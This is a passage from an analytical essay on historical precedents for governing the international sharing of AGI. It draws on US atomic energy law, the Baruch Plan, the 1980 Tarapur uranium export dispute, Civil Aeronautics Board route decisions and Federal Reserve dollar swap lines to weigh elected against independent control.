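In July 1949 the administration proposed a much fuller partnership with Britain at a private meeting with congressional leaders. *Memo of Telephone Conversation* (Acheson, 1949) records that two Republican senators, William Knowland and Eugene Millikin, afterwards offered to resign from the Joint Committee. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) records that Secretary of State Dean Acheson returned on 27 July with the president's assurances about procedure. Most members were relieved, but Hickenlooper still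 called the proposals contrary to law, and Millikin thought American negotiators could get what they wanted "without even taking their coats off".

Knowland wanted the president to say plainly that he could not act without formal approval from Congress. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson urged the committee not to press for this. The senators therefore stopped the plan without settling who had final authority, and voters learned little about why.

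Talks with the British went on that autumn and collapsed in early 1950, when police in London arrested Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs, a physicist in Britain's atomic programme, had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, as part of the wartime British team, and had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for years. The *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was one of the committee's secretaries and a Soviet agent who also passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

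The senators did not know about either man, so this does not show good judgement. But Fuchs held a senior post at Britain's main atomic laboratory until his arrest, and anything the Americans sent there might have reached Moscow. Congress's ban probably limited the damage by luck. Even an inspection might not have found the leak, since British security officers had investigated Fuchs and cleared him.

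Congress made its first exception in Public Law 235 (1951), which permitted some sharing of restricted data but not of weapon designs. The commission had to judge that the other country's security standards were adequate. The president had to determine in writing that the arrangement would help American security, and the Joint Committee had to receive 30 days' notice. In this early example of a divided sharing decision, a largely independent body could stop a transfer on security grounds but could not make one without the president.

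### Britain's own bomb and the 1958 agreement

Before the 1946 Act passed, Britain had announced that it would build plutonium reactors, so the Act's ban did not cause the British atomic programme. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to make a bomb, without telling the full Cabinet. British scientists tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952, with far less American help than Attlee had expected. In 1957 they tested a hydrogen bomb.

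The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the earlier law. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to help other countries develop peaceful atomic power, and the new Act let him do so through formal agreements. It also let the United States tell allies what they needed to know to plan for using atomic weapons or defending against them, such as the weapons' size and effects, but it still did not allow sharing how to build one.

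The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Later that month Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Congress agreed, and Eisenhower signed the amendments on 2 July 1958. They allowed the United States to share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified; France did not test its first bomb until 1960.

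The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It let them exchange information on designing and making nuclear weapons, and let the United States sell Britain a submarine reactor and its fuel. Congress had 30 days to object but did not, and the agreement took effect on 4 August. A 1959 amendment also allowed transfers of nuclear material and non-nuclear parts of weapons. The provision for these transfers had to be renewed periodically, usually for ten years at a time in recent decades, until the governments removed its expiry date in 2024.

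Congress had therefore shown that a legislature can refuse to share weapon designs for twelve years, even with a close ally and sometimes against the president's wishes. But the ban did not stop Britain from becoming a nuclear power, and it led to years of duplicated work within the alliance. The "substantial progress" condition limited the spread of weapons by denying help to beginners, but it also meant that an ally had to build a bomb on its own before it could get help. A similar rule for AGI would give an ally with good engineers a reason to start a rival project.

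The 1958 agreement has lasted under thirteen presidents, while the two governments replaced the Quebec Agreement after less than five years. The 1958 agreement lasted partly because Britain by then had something to trade, including its own research and test results. A statute also authorized the agreement, and Congress had the chance to reject it. A president who wanted to abandon it would have to repudiate a public commitment that both elected branches had allowed.

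### Section 123 agreements

The Mutual Defence Agreement is a section 123 agreement, named after the part of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that sets out the procedure. It is unusual because most of these agreements cover civilian nuclear power. The United States must have one with a country before American companies can export major items such as reactors or fuel to it, and a commission then licenses most individual exports.

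The State Department negotiates a civilian nuclear agreement with technical help from the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work in 1975, gives the president its views. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not create an unreasonable risk to it.

The law normally requires the other country to promise, among other things, to accept international inspections, to protect the material from theft, not to use it for explosives, and not to pass it on without American consent. If a country without nuclear weapons tests a bomb, the United States can demand its exports back. This right would be much less useful for model weights than for fuel.

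Congress then has about 90 days in session to examine a civilian agreement, or 60 for a military one. The agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can veto such a resolution, as with arms sales. If the president wants to omit one of the required promises from a civilian agreement, Congress must vote to approve the agreement.

Under the 1946 Act, by contrast, nothing could be shared until Congress voted to allow it. This difference matters more than the number of days Congress has to review an agreement, because a divided or distracted Congress blocks sharing when its approval is required, but permits it when sharing can go ahead unless Congress objects. Section 123 uses both rules, with stricter requirements for the president when an agreement is riskier. The U.S. Code still bars exchanges of restricted data except in ways Congress has authorized.

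The waiting period can be useful even when Congress does not vote. George W. Bush sent Congress an agreement with Russia in May 2008 and withdrew it in September, after Russia went to war with Georgia. Barack Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect the following January. If the first version had taken effect on signature, cooperation could have begun before the war changed American opinion.

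### A world authority for atomic energy

While Congress was debating its ban in 1946, the administration was preparing an offer to give control of atomic energy to an international body. A board of five consultants drafted the plan for a committee led by Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the board, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

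The consultants doubted that inspectors could police a simple ban on bombs. A plant making fuel for power stations does much the same work as one making material for weapons, so a government could run a fuel plant legally and divert its output to weapons. They proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants. Any national government caught operating one would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove what it intended to make.

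Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen partly because senators trusted him, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he proposed that the authority should:

- control the world's uranium and thorium;
- manage every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and own what it produced;
- have the only right to do research on atomic explosives;
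- license safer activities, such as research reactors, medical tracers and some power production.

The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. It would also do its own leading research, because Baruch thought inspectors could recognise misuse only if they knew as much as the people they were inspecting. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how, but only in stages, as the controls took effect.

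Baruch's main addition was a proposal to remove the veto over punishing countries that broke the rules. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such punishment, even its own. Baruch estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for argument. Acheson thought the change added little, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

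Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later and proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also rejected any change to the veto. In July he said the American proposals were unacceptable, as a whole or in part. As the Soviets saw it, Baruch's plan would open their mines and industry to a body in which the United States and its allies could outvote them, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage.

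That autumn, a technical committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. The Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because the information, mostly American, was incomplete. Nobody refuted the finding, but it did not settle who should give up what first.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the UN's atomic commission approved a version of the plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it. Negotiators admitted an impasse in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

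Wu criticises the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. A better offer might still have failed. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes of this kind can win wide support that is fragile and partly cynical.

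The plan is also a harder test of premise 2 than a domestic board would be. Nobody proposed creating the authority without going through elected government. Baruch had promised the Senate in writing that he would make no agreement without Congress's consent, and a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. If elected governments may join alliances that oblige them to fight, it is hard to see why they could never agree to such an authority.

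The difficulty would have come afterwards, when American voters could not have removed the authority's managers and their president could not have reversed its decisions about where to put a plant or whom to license. A Mexican amendment, printed in the atomic commission's report to the United Nations (1946), would have explicitly denied every government a veto over the authority's work. The authority would have needed that independence, because controls that any great power could switch off would not have reassured the others. But independence would also have denied elected leaders the kind of override that makes delegation to a domestic body easier to defend.

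Supporters of an authority above governments could answer that voters would have gained a say in exchange over whether other countries built the bomb, which no election could give them. This is the best argument for such an authority, and it depends on rivals joining. The United States could have left a failed authority and started making bombs again, but it could not have taken back the know-how it had disclosed.

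## Uranium for India, 1980: an independent commission refuses and the President overrides

Even after a section 123 agreement has opened nuclear trade with a country, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license each shipment of reactor fuel. In 1980 its five members had fixed terms and protection from dismissal, so it was an independent body in the sense used here. Congress let the commission deny foreign governments a dangerous technology, but let the president overrule it. This arrangement is the closest working precedent for giving an independent body part of the decision to share AGI. Its hardest test came when India wanted fuel for its Tarapur power station.

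### How the licensing law works

Congress created the procedure in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It is now in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2155*, and it has five steps:

1. The secretary of state consults other departments and tells the commission whether the executive thinks the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". This should normally take no more than 60 days. The commission cannot issue a licence unless the executive's judgment is favourable.
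2. The commission decides whether the export meets criteria that Congress has written into law. It considers the buyer's promises and any other information the government holds. If the export meets the criteria, the commission must grant the licence.
3. If the commission cannot find that the export meets them, it must publish its decision, with its reasons and any separate opinions, and send the application to the president.
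4. The president may authorise the export by executive order. He must first determine that withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the country's defence and security.
5. The president must send the order to Congress and explain why the export should go ahead despite the commission's decision. Congress then has 60 days in session to block it by a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

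The criteria mostly concern the buyer's promises and largely match those in a section 123 agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. The buyer needs American consent to reprocess the material (separate out the plutonium that forms in used fuel).

The commission can therefore stop an export that the executive wants, but it cannot force one that the executive opposes. It also cannot refuse a licence just because it dislikes the buyer's government. Congress has no special right to review a licence that the commission approves, but a refusal brings in both the president and Congress, and forces the president to defend the export in public.

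The law also stops the commission from blocking an export by doing nothing. If it has not decided within 120 days of receiving the executive's judgment, the president can take over the application, subject to the same test and the same review by Congress. The president must wait longer if the commission is holding public proceedings or if the executive has not answered its questions.

### The first shipments to Tarapur

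In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to the nuclear power plant at Tarapur, near Bombay. The uranium was too weakly enriched for a bomb, but the reactors turned some of it into plutonium. India promised not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful, but it shocked Congress and was one of the main reasons for the 1978 Act.

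The Act's strictest criterion was "full-scope safeguards", meaning IAEA inspections of all of a country's peaceful nuclear facilities, not only those using American material. India refused them. Congress had allowed two years for negotiations before the criterion took effect, so the commission could license fuel for India until then.

Its members found this difficult. John Ahearne, the commission's chairman in 1980, told senators at a two-day hearing that the commissioners had tied 2 to 2 on a shipment in 1978 (U.S. Senate, *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). The application then went to Carter, who authorised it. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978), the shipment was about seven tons, and the House rejected a resolution to block it by 227 votes to 181.

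In March 1979 the commission approved another shipment by 3 votes to 2. Ahearne, who had joined after the tied vote, voted in favour and wrote a 30-page opinion. He was impressed that India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, had turned away from nuclear explosions. Ahearne was judging a foreign leader's intentions, and it is not obvious that an expert on reactors is better qualified to do that than a diplomat.

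### The commission's refusal

By May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had two more applications for Tarapur fuel and five for replacement parts. The executive had recommended approving all of them. On 16 May it issued its decision, *In the Matter of Edlow International Company* (1980), named after the firm applying on India's behalf. The commission could not find that any of the seven exports met the criteria. The vote was 4 to 0, and the absent fifth member, Richard Kennedy, would have voted the same way.

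The main dispute was about dates. Full-scope safeguards were compulsory for applications filed after 10 September 1979, and for earlier ones if the first shipment would occur after 10 March 1980. India had applied for both loads of fuel before the September date, but neither had been shipped by the March date.

The State Department argued that India was exempt because it had reasonably expected the fuel to ship in time. The commission replied that Congress had wanted a "guillotine". The department's reading would let a buyer escape the criterion even if the executive took years to give its views on an application.

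The commission probably had the better reading of the law, but the result was hard on India. In August 1979 the commission had asked how a change of government in Delhi affected the case, and the State Department did not reply until 7 May 1980, two months after the deadline. Senator Charles Percy, who helped write the Act, told the hearing that India had filed in time and that the United States had caused the delay. An ally that depended on another country's AGI might have the same complaint if it lost access because officials were slow to process its renewal.

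The commission's other objection was that India's promises might not last. Indian officials had made clear that if the fuel stopped, they would consider themselves free to reprocess the 200 tons of used fuel they already had. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote that this fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium. Indira Gandhi, who had replaced Desai by the time of the decision, had also not ruled out further explosions. Ahearne cited this in explaining why he no longer thought India met the criteria, as he had in 1979.

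The commissioners added that their decision was not a recommendation "one way or the other" on whether India should have the fuel. Their separate opinions support this, because the commissioners disagreed about the policy but agreed that the exports did not meet the law's criteria. Kennedy said he would support a decision by the president to authorise the exports, while Gilinsky and another commissioner, Peter Bradford, thought an exception would badly damage the Act.

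Ahearne told the senators that the commission should not make foreign policy, and that this case had needed little debate because the law was clear. The voting record supports him. The commissioners split 2 to 2 and then 3 to 2 when they had to judge whether India's promises were good enough, but none of them dissented once Congress had set a deadline for a specific requirement. A legislature that wants an independent body to make findings about AGI should therefore write criteria that require as little guesswork as possible about a foreign government.

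### An announcement before the decision

Gilinsky also objected to the State Department saying, a week before the commission published its decision, that the president was ready to authorise the fuel if the commission did not approve it. Under the law, the president was supposed to decide after reviewing the commission's reasons. He thought the department's statement had committed the administration to ignoring those reasons, whatever they turned out to be.

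He pointed out that the president had a more straightforward option, which was to waive the full-scope safeguards criterion before the commission ruled. The Act allowed this if the president made the same finding about non-proliferation or security that an override required. The commission would then have applied only the remaining criteria. Ahearne and Joseph Hendrie, another commissioner, told the hearing that they might have voted differently after such a waiver. Gilinsky doubted that it would have changed the result, because all the commissioners had also found that the exports failed the other criteria.

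A waiver would also have gone to Congress, but it would have meant admitting that India needed an exception, and the administration preferred to argue that the rule did not apply.

The early announcement suggests that independent findings may not inform a president's choice. However, it does not seem to have put pressure on the commissioners, who unanimously rejected the department's reading of the law a week later. They could do this safely because the president could not dismiss them for it.

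### Carter's override and the votes in Congress

The Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1980), a legal opinion of 6 June, advised the White House that the export criteria bound only the commission. The president had only to make the finding about non-proliferation or security, and could rely on his own reading of the grace period in making it. The commission's refusal required him to make this finding himself but did not limit what he could find.

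Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, told Congress on 19 June that he was authorising 39,718 kilograms of fuel, along with the replacement parts. He gave several reasons:

- Supplying the fuel would keep the United States in dialogue with India about safeguards and further explosions.
- India would have no grounds for claiming that the United States had broken their agreement, and so no excuse to reprocess the used fuel.
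- The safeguards on fuel that the United States had already supplied would continue.
- The United States needed better relations with India because of the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The last reason is the clearest example of one the commission could not have considered. Its criteria did not allow it to weigh Afghanistan, and its members had no authority to decide how much non-proliferation policy to give up for India's help against the Soviet Union. If the commission's refusal had been final, Carter could have changed the result only by persuading Congress to pass a law.

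The argument about used fuel is less convincing. Gilinsky told senators that it would also justify every later shipment until the agreement ended in 1993, and that each shipment would add to the plutonium India could threaten to use. "If we are now worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium," he said, "we are going to be twice as worried about 200 bombs' worth." Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, called it blackmail. The prediction was never fully tested, because France took over the supply in 1982 with American agreement. A state that shared AGI weights could face similar pressure, because the recipient might threaten to ignore the conditions on its copy unless it also received the next model.

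Carter said his decision set no precedent, because he still believed India's applications fell within the grace period. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearing, thought it would be hard to refuse other countries after this. He said that if the shipment went ahead, Congress should at least consider changing the Act to admit that the United States was now deciding case by case.

In June, Muskie (1980) had reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that the Senate was unlikely to block the fuel. On 18 September the House voted 298 to 98 to block it. Six days later, after more than seven hours of debate, the Senate narrowly rejected the resolution. Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948* records 46 senators for blocking the export and 48 against, so the resolution would have passed if two senators had changed sides.

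Carter, who faced an election in about six weeks, telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published diplomatic records. India's government welcomed the result and thanked him.

### What the commission added

The commission's most useful contribution was a public argument. Members of Congress could read why five specialists thought the exports failed the law's criteria, why the State Department disagreed, and why the president wanted to go ahead anyway. In the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, by contrast, neither the company nor Congress could see the government's evaluation. Tarapur also involved secret diplomacy, but the law still required the commission to publish its reasons and the president to answer them.

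The commission also made an exception harder to grant. Carter had to sign the order, defend it to Congress, and spend time during an election campaign winning over individual senators. Hamilton worried that shared power would let each side blame the other for a bad decision. In this case, voters who disliked the export could tell that Carter was responsible, because he had authorised it after the commission refused.

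The dispute also hurt the United States, because it gave other buyers reason to think that American agreements to supply fuel were not entirely reliable. India had to wait, and the House voted by three to one to stop fuel that the president had promised. Defenders of the Act could answer that Congress intended this doubt, because it wanted countries to know that they would lose their fuel if they refused inspections. But India got its fuel without accepting full-scope safeguards, so it had little reason to believe the threat.

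The commission's technical staff contributed less than they might have. They had estimated when Tarapur would need more fuel, and Ahearne told the hearing that, by their estimates, the second load did not have to leave until about September 1981. Gilinsky noted that one staff report put the next required delivery of finished fuel as late as December 1982. These dates mattered to Glenn because the agreement did not allow India to hold more fuel than the station needed for efficient operation. He asked whether the United States could send one load and hold back the other.

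Ahearne personally agreed that India did not seem to need the second load yet. But he explained that the commission had not ruled on the question because a regulator makes only the decisions it has to make, and the exports had already failed on other grounds. The staff's estimate might have supported a compromise, but the law did not require the commission to propose one. If Congress wants an independent body's technical findings for a decision about AGI, it should require the body to report them even when one failed criterion is enough for it to refuse.

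### The reactor near the volcanoes

The commission had licensed the export of a Westinghouse reactor to the Philippines ten days before it refused the fuel for India. The site was in an earthquake zone, close to four volcanoes and about 12 miles from a large American naval base. The commission did not examine what an accident would do to people in the Philippines, including the 32,000 American service members at two nearby bases. Environmental groups sued, arguing that without such a review the commission could not know whether the export would harm American security or public health.

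The D.C. Circuit upheld the licence in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981). Judge Malcolm Wilkey reasoned that the commission could leave these questions to the executive. The Philippines had its own regulator and did not want American officials imposing their standards on it. The president "has the last word on nuclear exports", Wilkey wrote, and the executive was best placed to judge what an accident would mean for alliances and military bases. He saw the commission as an "independent, expert check" on the executive's technical findings, but thought it might damage the executive's strategic judgments by trying to duplicate them.

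This is close to the division that the argument for elected control would allow, with experts checking facts and the president making strategic choices. But Wilkey spoke only for himself on foreign policy. Judge Spottswood Robinson upheld the licence because the law was unclear and courts then deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute. He rejected Wilkey's foreign policy reasoning and stressed that Congress had wanted the commission to be a strong check on the executive.

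Robinson was also troubled that the commission had approved the reactor with "virtually no technical review" of the possible effects on health, safety and the environment. The commissioners could not insist on inspecting a site in another country, and Gilinsky argued that safety would depend mostly on how well the plant's managers and operators did their jobs, which no review in Washington could settle. But Bradford thought the commission should at least have examined the site and the design.

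The two cases fit poorly with the idea that an independent body will concentrate on what it knows best. In May 1980 the commission assessed whether India's government would keep its promises, which was largely a political question, but declined to assess whether a reactor near volcanoes was safe, which was much closer to its expertise. In both cases it was following the law as it understood it, since the criteria required it to examine a buyer's assurances but did not clearly require it to examine safety abroad.

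### The override after 1980

The override has two known uses, for the Tarapur shipments of 1978 and 1980. It may have been rare because the executive has to support an export before the commission can rule on it, and because most buyers accept the inspections that the law requires. With only two cases, it is hard to predict how well the procedure would work if disagreements were frequent. They might be frequent under an AGI-sharing law, especially in its early years, before there is agreement on what counts as adequate security.

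Congress's power to overturn the President's decision, the last step of the procedure, has also become much weaker. Carter told Congress in 1980 that he doubted it could constitutionally overturn his decisions by a resolution he could not veto, and the Supreme Court took essentially that view three years later in *Chadha*. Congress then rewrote its procedure for arms sales, but 42 USC 2155 still provides for a concurrent resolution, which almost certainly could not bind a president today.

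The 1980 votes show how much harder it is for Congress to block an export if it must override a veto. The House's 298 votes to block the fuel, about three-quarters of those cast, would have been enough. But the Senate would have needed 63 of the 94 votes cast, and only 46 senators voted to block it. A president who overrode the commission now could lose such a vote by a wide margin and still export the material.

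The commission is no longer independent in the sense used here. Donald Trump fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired, and his term ran until 2029. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the White House also replaced the chair and began reviewing all the commission's draft rules. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss commissioners without giving a reason.

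The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses nuclear exports. Its export rules were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026, though the commission was preparing to change them. In March the commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a final rule called "Revisions to Export Requirement" for June. By September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the date as 27 August. Neither list includes a public comment period, and it is not clear what the rule would change.

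*The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by the law professor Jud Mathews in The Regulatory Review, argues that the commissioners must still carry out the duties Congress gave them, whatever the president wants. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute as Robinson did in 1981, so a president cannot simply order the commission to adopt a convenient reading. But enforcing these limits would require a lawsuit, and a court might not rule until the fuel had left.

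If the Tarapur dispute happened now, the president could tell the commissioners to accept the State Department's reading of the grace period, and could dismiss any who refused. If they complied, the commission would issue the licence itself, so the president would have no override to explain and the application would never reach Congress.

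## Air routes, dollar swap lines and the 2026 rulings on independent agencies

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, which ended the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence. The Court kept the protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve. The Fed's decisions matter abroad because it chooses which foreign central banks may borrow dollars from it. An older agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, chose which airlines could fly abroad, but only with the president's approval.

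### Air routes and the president

Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, an airline that wanted a domestic route had to show the board that the public needed the service and that the airline could provide it. The board's members had fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had no part in awarding domestic routes.

Congress wrote different rules for routes to foreign countries and to American possessions overseas. The board had to send the president a copy of each application before holding a hearing and show him its decision before publishing it. He could approve, reject or change any part of the decision for any reason.

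In the 1940s two American companies, Chicago and Southern Air Lines and the Waterman Steamship Corporation, competed for air routes to the Caribbean. The Civil Aeronautics Board sent its decision to President Harry Truman, who told it to make changes. The board published only the revised version, which gave a route to Chicago and Southern and nothing to Waterman. Truman said he had considered "certain factors relating to our broad national welfare". Waterman asked a court to review the order.

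The Supreme Court refused by 5 votes to 4. Jackson (1948), in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman S.S. Corp*, gave three main reasons for the majority:

- The president acts on intelligence reports that he is right to keep secret. Judges should not overturn his decision without seeing them, and should not hold closed sessions in order to see them.
- Even if judges knew everything, foreign policy decisions are political. They require predictions that courts are not equipped to make, and they belong to people "directly responsible to the people whose welfare they advance or imperil".
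- There was no suitable moment for a court to step in. Until the president approved it, the board's order was only a recommendation. Once he had, the order contained his own political judgment. A ruling between the two would have been advice that he could ignore, and federal courts do not give advice.

The second reason is very close to premise 2, that voters must be able to remove whoever controls foreign policy. But Jackson was explaining why judges should stay out, and he said such decisions belong to the legislature as well as the executive. He did not object to the board holding the hearings and drafting the order, although voters could not remove its members either. His opinion supports giving elected leaders the last word but does not require them to do all the work.

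Justice William Douglas wrote the dissent. The Act let courts review any order of the board except one about a foreign airline, and both of these companies were American. Waterman's complaints also had little to do with foreign policy. Waterman said the board had no substantial evidence that Chicago and Southern was fit to run the route, and had refused to reopen the case when its rival's circumstances changed. Douglas thought a court could check those points without reviewing the president's part of the decision. He also noted that the majority's ruling would stop courts from reviewing orders about flights between two towns in Alaska.

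Douglas's approach would suit a law on sharing AGI better. Suppose Congress forbade transferring model weights to any site without a valid security certificate, and a court found that inspectors had never visited a certified site. The court could cancel that site's certificate without questioning the president's choice of ally. Jackson's third reason would not apply, because the certificate would be a legal condition of the transfer, not a recommendation.

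The 1938 Act had another weakness, which neither opinion discussed at length. The president saw the board's decision before the public did, so nobody outside the government could compare what the board had wanted with what he had ordered. His power was therefore closer to instructing the board than to overriding it. By contrast, when Jimmy Carter approved uranium exports to India in 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already published its reasons for refusing.

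Congress later moved towards Douglas's position. From 1978 the president could reject the board's decision on an international route only for reasons of foreign relations or national defence, not because he preferred a different airline. If he left the decision alone, a court could review it. The board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation now awards these routes. A president who rejects one of its decisions must publish his reasons as far as national security allows.

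### How a dollar swap line works

Many foreign banks borrow dollars for a few weeks at a time and lend them for years. If their lenders stop renewing the loans, the banks need dollars at once, but their central bank can create only its own currency. A swap line lets that central bank get dollars from the Fed.

Suppose one dollar costs 1,000 won, and the Bank of Korea wants $10 billion. The Fed provides the dollars in exchange for 10 trillion won. The Bank of Korea then lends the dollars to Korean banks for 84 days. At the end, the two central banks return the same amounts, even if a dollar now costs 1,200 won. If the interest rate is 4 per cent a year, the Bank of Korea also pays the Fed about $93 million in interest.

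If a Korean bank fails to repay, the Bank of Korea bears the loss and still owes the Fed. The Fed loses money only if the Bank of Korea itself defaults and the won it gave the Fed in exchange have lost value.

### Choosing four countries in October 2008

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, also controls the swap lines. Its voters are the Fed's governors and some of the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. The U.S. president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them, but neither chooses the bank presidents.

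During the financial crisis, the committee let a much smaller group act for it. In September 2008 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, asked for temporary authority to use swap lines as needed, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008*. He preferred to have no limit, "so I know I've got my own bazooka here". The authority would go to a subcommittee of three: Bernanke, the vice chairman of the Fed's board, and the vice chairman of the committee, who is by custom the president of the New York Fed. No elected politician had appointed the New York Fed president, one of the three people handling these loans to foreign central banks.

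The lines grew quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* (2008) shows Bernanke proposing a large increase on 29 September. By late October the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland could borrow without a fixed limit. The committee then added the New Zealand dollar to its list of permitted currencies, so the subcommittee could open a line with New Zealand without further approval.

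On 29 October the Fed announced lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. According to a Reuters report reproduced in Mosler Economics' *More USD swap lines*, each country could borrow up to $30 billion, and the lines would expire on 30 April 2009 unless the Fed renewed them.

The committee's discussion went beyond banking. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, members considered how the swap lines would fit with a new lending facility at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), how the Fed should govern them, and which countries to include. Several members brought up international reserves, which matter because a country with plenty of dollars might not seem to need more.

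A country that needs foreign money may turn to several powers at once, as South Korea did during the 2008 financial crisis. South Korea still had about $201 billion in reserves at the end of 2008, but they had fallen for eight months in a row that year, and the decline was alarming investors. Mosler Economics' *Fed balance sheet* reproduces a report from early 2009 that the Bank of Korea had drawn $13.35 billion from the Fed. The bank had also expanded its swap lines with China and Japan to $30 billion each. A country that needs AGI would probably turn to several powers too.

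The Fed said publicly that it wanted to help economies that were fundamentally sound and well managed. Paulson (2008), in *Statement by U.S. Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Federal Reserve*, described "strong performing emerging market economies" that the crisis had hurt. These descriptions are too loose to explain fully which countries got swap lines. India, Indonesia and Chile did not get them, and an official in one of those countries could not have learned from either description what the country had to change to qualify.

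Deciding whether another country is well managed also means judging its government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make a similar judgment about India's promises, and its members split. The Fed had more relevant expertise, since its economists study foreign banks and budgets. But calling one government prudent and leaving its neighbour without a swap line affects US relations with both.

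In a statement the same day, Henry Paulson treated the swap lines as diplomacy. He linked them to a meeting of finance ministers in São Paulo and a leaders' summit in Washington that November. He mentioned Brazil, Mexico and Korea, which would all attend the summit, but not Singapore. The administration was therefore taking some credit for a decision that legally belonged to the Fed.

The Fed's standing rules required the chairman to keep the Treasury secretary fully informed about foreign currency operations and to consult him on policy. But consultation did not give the secretary a veto, and the president had no power to cancel a swap line.

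### The Treasury's loan to Argentina

The Treasury can arrange swaps too, using its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934. Congress does not vote on each loan. By law, the secretary controls the fund with the president's approval, and no other official can review the secretary's decisions.

In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion swap line with Argentina's central bank and bought pesos to support the currency. Argentina was about to hold legislative elections, and its president, Javier Milei, was an ally of Donald Trump. Trump said at the White House that the United States would not be generous if Milei's side lost. Milei's party won, and according to the Treasury, Argentina had repaid what it borrowed by January 2026.

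The Fed would have found this loan very hard to justify. Argentina had defaulted many times, most recently in 2020, so few people would have called it well managed. For a president, though, helping a friendly government is a legitimate aim of foreign policy, and Americans who objected knew whom to blame, which is all that Premise 2 requires.

But the Argentine loan also shows what a borrower risks when access depends on a politician. Before Argentina's legislative election, the American president told voters that the result could affect the loan, a condition the Fed's swap lines did not carry. A president who controlled foreign access to AGI could make a similar threat.

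### Do the swap lines refute premise 2?

Calling swap lines banking rather than foreign policy does not save premise 2 if foreign policy includes decisions that change how strong another state is and how other states respond. Dollars can stop a banking collapse, and a government that doesn't receive them may turn to China. The Fed has chosen who gets swap lines without a president being able to overrule it, so premise 2 does not accurately describe how the United States has always behaved.

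Defenders of the premise could reply that this only shows the Fed has too much power. That reply has some support, because Congress never passed a law specifically about swap lines, and the Fed relies on an old power to buy and sell foreign currency. Still, Congress has known about the lines for decades and left them in place, which suggests that elected politicians are fairly comfortable with them.

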